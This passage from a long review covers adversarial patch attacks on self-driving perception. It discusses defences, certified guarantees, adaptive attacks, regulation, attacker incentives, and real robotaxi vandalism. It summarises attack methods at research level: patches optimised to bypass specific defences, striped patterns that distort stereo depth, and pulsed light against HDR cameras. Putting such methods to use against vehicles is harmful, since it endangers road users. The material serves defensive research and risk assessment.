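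Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, also found earlier networks to be weak or not robust at all. They got better results by starting from a backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier, which cut training time by a factor of up to six. They tested this on everyday scenes rather than driving data.

### Finding the patch and removing it

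Many defences try to erase a patch before the detector processes the image. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) dampens regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Segment and Complete (SAC) marks the patch with a trained segmentation network, extends the marked area to a complete shape, and removes it. NutNet removes regions that don't fit what its generative network has learned about ordinary images.

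*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences on photographs of pedestrians, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. The table shows the average precision for pedestrians under hiding attacks.

| Defence | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 4.6 (mean for the weakest detector) |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
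| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |

NutNet took about 71 milliseconds per image, and SAC took 44 milliseconds. At 35 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in 71 milliseconds, which may be acceptable if the rest of the software is fast. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for use in a moving car.

Patches that look natural are harder to remove. Without a defence, a patch made to resemble an ordinary picture reduced average precision only to 73.5, while a typical noisy patch reduced it to 36.6. But NutNet raised the score by only 7 points against the natural patch, compared with 31 points against the noisy one, and SAC made no difference against the natural patch. A natural patch is therefore much weaker than a noisy one but keeps most of its effect when a defence is active.

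When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD found and removed them but also tended to mistake people for patches. On a road, removing a person from the image would have the same result as a successful hiding attack.

Some defences fail because they were trained on too narrow a range of patches. With the original version of SAC, average precision was 4.2 against one clothing pattern. It rose to 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, which did not include that pattern.

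### Guarantees against patches of a given size

With a certified defence, researchers can prove that no patch of a given size can hide a particular object in a particular image, whatever the attacker prints on the patch. *DetectorGuard* was an early defence of this kind for detectors, and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to many more objects.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. Suppose an image 1,200 pixels wide has a pedestrian in columns 300 to 340 and a patch in columns 600 to 700. When the software blanks out everything to the right of a line near column 500, the detector receives the whole pedestrian but none of the patch. If the detector finds the pedestrian there, it will do so whatever the patch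 looks like.

Researchers repeat this check for every position the patch could occupy. They certify the pedestrian only if, for each position, at least one patch-free part of the image gives a usable box. Even where the check fails, an attacker might be unable to find a pattern that works.

The software also has to merge the results, because the same object appears in many partial images. It discards a box from a partial image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. An attacker might try to exploit this rule with a false box, so the proof has to cover that case. Suppose the pedestrian's true box has 4,000 pixels and the partial image gives a box of 3,000 pixels entirely inside it. If this box survives, it covers 75% of the pedestrian. If a box from the full image replaces it, the replacement must contain more than 1,800 of those 3,000 pixels,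 so it covers more than 45% of the pedestrian.

Either way, the driving software receives a "person" box that overlaps the pedestrian. But the guarantee doesn't limit how large the box can be, so the box may show that someone is there but not exactly where.

The next table shows the share of objects that Xiang and colleagues certified with the detector YOLOR against one square patch covering 1% of the image. They set YOLOR to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO without an attack.

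| Where the attacker may place the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

In an image of 1,200 × 800 pixels, a patch of 1% is about 98 pixels square. For the 1,100-pixel camera from earlier examples, that is a poster 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres, or 45 centimetres wide at 5 metres. The patch could cover almost all of a pedestrian whose box is 40 × 100 pixels, which helps to explain the low figures in the last row. That row also applies to an attacker who may put the patch anywhere, and is the one relevant to stickers on a stop sign. Xiang and colleagues could certify only 5.1% of objects on a sample of VOC images against two patches of 0.5% each, like the sticker group's pair of stickers.

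Without an attack, ObjectSeeker lowers average precision on VOC only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9%, but it needs 120 additional detector runs per image. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. They also suggest applying the defence to only some frames.

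In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) certify individual pixels. One version of their method divides the image into columns as wide as the largest allowed patch and makes five copies, each showing every fifth column. An inpainting network fills in the hidden columns, an ordinary segmentation network labels each copy, and the five copies vote on every pixel. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can change at most two votes. If all five copies label a pixel as road, at least three of those votes will remain whatever the patch contains.

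On everyday scenes, the method guaranteed the correct label for an average of 46% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. A weaker guarantee, that the software will detect any attack that changes the label, held for 63% of pixels against a 1% patch.

The vote could be dangerous for pedestrians. A patch covering 0.5% of a 1,024 × 512 pixel map is about 51 pixels wide, and so is each column. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide would usually appear in only one of the five copies. The inpainting network would probably fill the gap in the other four with background, and the vote would then delete the pedestrian even though there was no attack. The weaker guarantee avoids this problem because it only marks suspicious pixels and leaves the normal map unchanged. Both versions are too slow for driving. On five graphics processors, the vote took 1.2 hours to process 2,000 images and the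 weaker version took 2 hours, or about 2 to 4 seconds per image.

### New detectors for every frame

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, continually changes the weights that a white-box attacker needs to know. For each frame, a small network turns random numbers into weight adjustments that produce ten versions of a YOLO detector. Each version also shuffles the pixels within 4 × 4 blocks differently and has learned to detect objects in images shuffled that way. A patch may fool some versions but is unlikely to fool them all.

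Attacked objects and ordinary false alarms can both have low scores. AdROD distinguishes them by how much the ten versions' scores for the same spot vary. If the scores vary widely, AdROD treats this as a sign of an attack and keeps boxes there that it would otherwise discard.

The table compares AdROD with other defences in edited images. The last three columns show how often an attack succeeded.

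| Defence | Running time | mAP on normal images | SysAdv patch on stop sign | Square patch on person | Freely placed patch on car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 56.2 | 72.8% | 58.7% | 86.8% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 53.7 | 75.1% | 56.7% | 88.1% |
| LGS | 1.1 | 47.2 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| SAC | 5.6 | 55.8 | 72.8% | 12.4% | 53.4% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 55.7 | 65.1% | 33.6% | 87.3% |
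| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1.0 | 53.9 | 19.0% | 64.6% | 50.4% |
| AdROD, always on | 13.1 | 54.1 | 19.5% | 8.8% | 28.8% |

AdROD was the only defence that worked well against all three patches. Another group might find a smaller advantage, because Wu and colleagues designed AdROD, chose the tests and left the other defences at their original settings.

Running ten detectors is slow. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, AdROD processed 5.4 images a second, compared with 66.9 for the detector alone. Wu and colleagues therefore built a second version that normally runs one detector and a tracker, and switches on the additional detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays lost for three frames. This version ran at almost full speed in normal driving and averaged 13.9 images a second under attack, fast enough for the 100-millisecond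 deadline they cite.

In the outdoor test, a printed pattern on a stop sign succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames against the first version of the defence and 5.8% against the second. The defence was weaker in a test on another organisation's vehicle, which approached at 20 km/h and had a wider-angle camera. There, one pattern hid the sign in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with the first version and 34.5% with the second.

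The second version can only react to the loss of an object it has already tracked. The original SysAdv pattern worked best at long range, where it could prevent a track from forming, so the defence might switch on too late or not at all. Neither version addresses appearing attacks.

### Checking whether outputs agree

Another approach leaves the detector alone and looks for signs that its output is wrong. Li and Velipasalar run YOLOv3 on each frame and on a copy with slightly fewer brightness levels. Storing seven bits per colour instead of eight, for example, could turn a pixel value of 121 into 120. An ordinary image should give nearly the same boxes in both cases, while a delicate perturbation may stop working. The method raises an alarm if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold θ in three successive frames:

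$$D\big(f(x_{t-i}),\, f(T(x_{t-i}))\big) > \theta \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2$$

Here f is the detector, T is the reduction in brightness levels, and D is the difference between two sets of boxes. D gives small boxes less weight because they often change in harmless ways. The three-frame rule is based on how trackers work.

On driving videos with a strong digital attack, the method classified 85.37% of cases correctly. The same comparison on single frames reached 72.05%, and a single-frame version that used average precision to measure the difference reached 67.61%. The video method still makes too many errors for a car. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce an alarm about every five seconds at 20 frames a second. The method may also miss a printed patch with strong contrast, because the patch would hardly change when the image loses one bit.

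Chen and colleagues compare two tasks instead of two versions of an image. One network detects objects, and another performs instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. A box and an outline agree if they have the same label and overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The consistency score combines the share of boxes with a matching outline and the share of outlines with a matching box:

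$$C = \frac{2\, C_{\text{det}}\, C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}}$$

If the detector finds ten objects and the segmentation network finds eight, and six of these match, the matched share is 0.60 for the detector and 0.75 for the segmentation network, which gives a score of 0.67. For one pair of networks, the average score was 0.91 on normal driving images and 0.10 when an attack targeted the detector.

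The best pairs reached an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked image almost always scored lower than a randomly chosen normal one. The two networks together processed 20 images a second. The best pairs used the same type of backbone, even though attacks transferred easily between them. Both networks failed, but they detected different nonexistent objects in different places. Using the same type of backbone can therefore help reveal an attack, but it leaves the planner without a correct output from either network.

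These attacks caused errors throughout the image. A patch that hid one pedestrian would be much harder to detect this way. If the segmentation network found ten objects and the detector found nine of them, the score would be 0.95, higher than the average for normal images. Chen and colleagues report that their method detected a physical patch against traffic signs, but a score for the whole image seems poorly suited to detecting a single missing object.

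*AD²* similarly checks for contradictions between overlapping cameras. With any such method, the car still needs a way to respond to an alarm, because detecting a suspicious image does not show where the pedestrian is.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing patches may fail against a patch designed to defeat it. An attacker who knows that a car uses a patch remover can optimise a patch against both the remover and the detector. Researchers therefore need to run adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows how the defence works.

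In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, SAC doubled average precision against existing patches, but patches optimised against SAC itself easily bypassed it. SAC finds patches with a neural network, so an attacker can use the network's gradient to make it miss the patch, just as an attack on a detector makes it miss a pedestrian.

LGS is vulnerable because it looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can avoid by adding a smoothness term to the loss. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a smooth stop-sign pattern succeeded in 37.5% of images without a defence and 41.4% with LGS. The smooth pattern was still less effective than the ordinary one, which succeeded in 72.8% of images without a defence.

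PAD held up better in Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests. They say its large segmentation model makes the attack hard to optimise, and that another defence, DIFFender, was hard to bypass because of its randomness. A stronger attack could still defeat either defence. Random JPEG compression and blur also seemed to protect segmentation networks until attackers averaged over the randomness.

The adaptive test of AdROD is open to similar doubt. Wu and colleagues gave the attacker everything except the random numbers the car would draw. The most effective patch succeeded in 25.7% of images, up from 19.5% for one computed without knowledge of the defence. But a patch optimised on ten sample detectors instead of two hid the sign from even the undefended detector in only about a quarter of images. This suggests that the optimisation had not worked well, and that an attacker with more time might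 do better.

Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to make the two networks agree on the same wrong objects. The consistency score rose to 0.52, from 0.34 under an attack that only fooled both networks, and the AUC fell to 95%. Li and Velipasalar did not test an adaptive attack. The guarantee of a certified defence doesn't depend on such tests, because the proof covers every pattern within the stated limits.

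### What the law requires

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. To get approval, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and must assess the risks for each vehicle type, take proportionate measures against them and test those measures. Afterwards, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

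The regulation does not mention adversarial examples or set a minimum level of robustness for neural networks. The threats listed in Annex 5 mostly concern servers, communication, software updates and vehicle data. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, which could include a printed pattern on a sign. The manufacturer and the authority judge how much protection is proportionate.

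The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to AI safety components in type-approved cars. Article 2(2) exempts them from most of the Act because the EU's regulations on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety are listed in Section B of Annex I. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further rules on such components under those two regulations. Any binding duty for carmakers to protect a detector specifically against adversarial examples would have to come from those vehicle rules.

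## Who would attack, and whether simpler means would do

The appropriate level of protection depends partly on how likely an attack is. Experiments show what a skilled team can make a detector do, but those teams did not want to hurt anyone. Someone who wants a car to stop or crash has many other methods, most of which require no knowledge of neural networks.

### Easier ways to defeat a stop sign

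Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) made this argument at length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They mainly criticised research on defences against small perturbations, which usually assumes that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

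Papers on such defences often used the stop sign as their motivating case. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. A subtle pattern takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the car's network. If the sign has been knocked over, there is no standing sign for any detector to find, whatever the light, distance or angle.

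Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and shops sell shirts with road signs printed on them. Carmakers therefore have to build cars that handle missing and false signs even if nobody attacks them. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a carmaker should accept more mistakes on ordinary signs in return for resistance to faint perturbations.

Most printed patterns are easy to see, so the criticism of invisible changes doesn't apply to them. An attacker could still get the same result by putting a bag over a sign, but this comparison works less well for other objects. A patch that hides a lorry from the car behind leaves the lorry in the road, where the car could hit it. Covering or removing a sign doesn't create a hidden obstacle like this.

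### What attackers pay for

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, extended the argument from signs to machine learning in general. They argue that attackers weigh costs against benefits and choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders should start with the most likely attacks. Researchers often ignore this. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 27% did not mention costs, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

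To see what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector that uses image classifiers gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers examined 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. The phishers had blurred, stretched or cropped logos, and restyled or omitted the company's name. None of these changes requires computing a gradient, though the researchers concede that they cannot prove how anyone made a particular page.

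Phishers attack for profit, so they have more reason than vandals to invest in better methods. But they can also try many pages at almost no cost or risk, which nobody can do with crashes. The study is good evidence that attackers prefer simple tricks when these work, but it doesn't show what they would do if simple tricks failed.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the defender's side into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary network, z the accuracy that a robust version gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary network, while the robust one makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. Leaving out the extra cost of training, and with the terms rearranged,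 the robust network is worth having if

$$p\,c_a\,(A - z) > (1 - p)\,c_n\,z$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to pA > z. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust network must be at least 94.05% accurate. If it gives up one percentage point of accuracy, it is worthwhile only when more than about one input in 95 is an attack. That threshold falls to about one input in 94,000 if an attack error is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

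Attacks probably make up far less than 1% of a car's inputs, which favours the ordinary network. But an attacker can choose the junction and the moment, so an error caused by an attack may be much worse than the average one. Most of a detector's ordinary errors, such as missing a parked car for one frame, are harmless. A carmaker would need values for p and cₐ to use the formula, but reliable ones are hard to obtain.

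Raff and colleagues see a need for robust networks in two situations: after a theft of the network or its data, and when customers receive the network as part of the product. Their example of the second is the anti-virus program Cylance. Anyone could take the program apart and extract a list of trusted text strings, and malicious files containing those strings then passed as harmless. None of their eight case studies concerns driving, but someone who buys a car also receives its network, and OpenPilot's code is public. An attacker who knows the weights is therefore more plausible for driver-assistance systems than for robotaxis, which stay under their operator's control.

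### What a pattern could add

The argument that attackers would use simpler means has three main replies. An adversarial pattern may be deniable, it can fool machines without endangering human drivers, and it can affect every car that runs the same software.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change could be easier to deny and could go undetected for longer. Drivers would probably report a missing stop sign quickly, while a sticker that looks like graffiti might stay up for weeks. The evidence for this is mixed. Fewer than half of the people surveyed about DiffSign thought its picture was likely to appear in daily life. Knocking down a sign is also easy to deny, because the wind could have done it. A computed pattern would be hard to explain as an accident once an investigator recognised it.

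The second reply has better support. A false stop sign would stop human drivers too, but DiffSign's pictures fooled two production cars far more reliably than they fooled people. Human drivers could also still read the stop signs that Chen and colleagues altered. An adversarial pattern might therefore suit someone who wants to harm only automated cars or their maker's reputation.

Shared software helps an attacker less than it first appears. Removing a sign also affects every car that passes, so an adversarial pattern affects more cars only if the attacker puts up many copies without anyone noticing. The pattern must also work on the cars' network, and few of the hiding patterns that researchers tried on production cars did. Shared software helps the manufacturer too, since one update could protect the whole fleet. Raff and colleagues recommend frequent retraining partly because it can shorten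 the useful life of an attack.

| Attacker's aim | Simpler means | What a pattern might add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or delay a robotaxi | Block it with a car or a cone | Almost nothing |
| Make cars drive past a stop sign | Cover or remove the sign | Human drivers still stop |
| Make cars brake for no reason | Put up or project a false stop sign | Fewer people notice it |
| Hide a vehicle or person from a car | Dazzle the camera | Nobody has to aim a light |

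### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Attackers can also use simpler means against perception itself. Two studies from 2026 misled cameras without computing a pattern for any particular network, so the attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights or rely on a pattern made for one network working on another.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If the lenses are a distance B apart, the focal length is f pixels and a point shifts by d pixels, the point's distance is

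$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

To find d, the software searches the second image for the patch that best matches a patch in the first. With a focal length of 1,100 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 13.2 pixels between the two images. If the back of the car carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 9.2 or 17.2 pixels matches almost as well. If the software picked one of those shifts, it would place the car at 14.3 or 7.7 metres.

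Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. Small differences from these steps presumably determine which of several near-identical matches the system picks. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The neural networks had a similar weakness even though nobody had optimised the stripes against them.

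The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then seemed closer than it was, and half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said the problem can also arise without an attacker, since fences and other regular structures have repeating patterns too.

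Making an obstacle seem farther away could be more dangerous than causing needless braking. At 40 km/h, the highest speed that Bhupathiraju and colleagues simulated, a car covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a 20-metre error could delay braking until it was too late. The driving result, however, concerns braking for a vehicle that seemed too close. The attack also applies only to cars that use stereo cameras to measure distance.

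### Pulsed light and merged exposures

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a flashing torch to attack high dynamic range (HDR) cameras. Many such cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in shadows, but merging them works only if the light stays constant. The torch flashes 120 times a second, a multiple of common frame rates, so the exposures receive unequal amounts of extra light. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but doesn't have to synchronise the torch exactly with the camera.

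The flashes can make the final image darker than it would be without the torch. On one home security camera, the median brightness of a dim scene was 11.2. A steady light raised it to 68.2 and flashes at random intervals raised it to 81.5, but the regular pulses lowered it to 9.0. Other cameras became brighter or lost contrast in parts of the image. A camera that was not using HDR also produced many darkened frames, so merged exposures do not explain every effect.

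For the driving test, Domeke and colleagues parked a car fitted with a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot. They placed a 2-watt torch 3 metres in front of the camera, at about the same height. The area of the image around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path, or a red one when an object was in the way, but it showed neither during the attack.

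The researchers do not claim that detection, planning or control failed, because they observed only the camera images and the screen. In the OpenPilot trials, they compared the pulsed torch with a torch that was switched off, not with a steady light. An ordinary bright torch 3 metres from the camera might have disrupted the display just as much.

Distance and daylight further limit the attack. In simulations with a 12-watt source, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in three-quarters of a second. By day, brightness changed by less than about 8%, even at the closest settings. At night, a 12-watt source 4 metres away darkened the image by 54.6%. The method therefore seems better suited to a stationary or slow car, which a traffic cone could obstruct more cheaply.

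### Cones, eggs and vandalism

In Denver, one man has repeatedly stopped Waymo's robotaxis with little more than a car and some traffic cones. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how he pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi and sets cones around it. The robotaxi treats the cones as marking an area it must not enter, so it stays put while he throws eggs at it. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police suspect him of at least 30 such attacks since the service began in September 2026.

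The attacks cost Waymo about $2,000 in total, or less than $70 each. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, though the city was still looking for a legal way to stop the man responsible. His motive is unknown, but Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that the car's registered owner is a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, so he may have a grievance against driverless taxis.

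The cones do much of what an adversarial pattern is supposed to do. They immobilise a driverless car, whereas a human driver could get out and move them. They should work on every car with the same cautious rule, and they cause no lasting damage. They exploit a weakness in the driving rule rather than a perception error, as the stop sign in a billboard advertisement did when the Tesla stopped for it. Because the cones are real, cameras and lidar should both detect them, and neither a more robust detector nor an extra sensor would help.

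Other interference has been cruder. Tangermann lists robotaxis that people set on fire during riots, covered in graffiti or left with slashed tyres, and mentions protesters who blocked the cars' cameras with cones. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports an arrest after a man attacked a robotaxi in East Hollywood in July 2026. The same month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described vandalism that left a passenger in danger. These attackers wanted to stop, damage or deface the cars, and a printed pattern would have been a poor way to do that. Their actions are weaker evidence of what someone would do to cause a crash and avoid suspicion.

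### No known attack with a pattern

None of these incidents involved an adversarial pattern, and there is no documented case of anyone using one maliciously on a public road. The most systematic search dates from August 2022, when Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. In a February 2023 talk on their paper, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, but that they could not yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

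Two search terms can easily miss a case, because a local news report about stickers on a sign would probably use neither. The database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. If a pattern made a car miss a stop sign and no crash followed, the driver might never know. After a crash, investigators could tell an attack from an ordinary failure only if they examined the sign, saved the camera images and tested whether the pattern had caused the miss.

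Stumpf puts Waymo's mileage without a driver at over 270 million miles, with about 4 million more each week. If no adversarial pattern caused a crash in that distance, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by 270 million, or one crash per 90 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive 90 million miles in about 22 weeks, so a record with no such crashes would still be compatible with a rate of roughly two a year. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which one determined attacker could suddenly change.

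The absence of cases is therefore good evidence that such attacks are not common, and it fits the view that people with a grudge against driverless cars prefer simpler methods. It is only weak evidence that the attacks would fail. We also can't infer much from it about future attackers, who would have less work to do if someone published a pattern that worked on a popular car.

Ordinary failures, by contrast, are easy to find. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a robotaxi in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that another robotaxi drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Neither event is clearly a perception failure. The first car may have detected the police cars but misinterpreted what they were doing,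 and the second may have detected the firework but treated it as harmless debris.

Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate. Even a full count of crashes and recalls would not show how the danger from adversarial patterns compares with that from ordinary perception errors, unless the records separated what a car failed to detect from what it detected and misjudged, and investigators had checked for tampering. Research detectors make mistakes without an attacker, and carmakers have to deal with such errors on every drive. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments in which moving one object around in an image sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel others.
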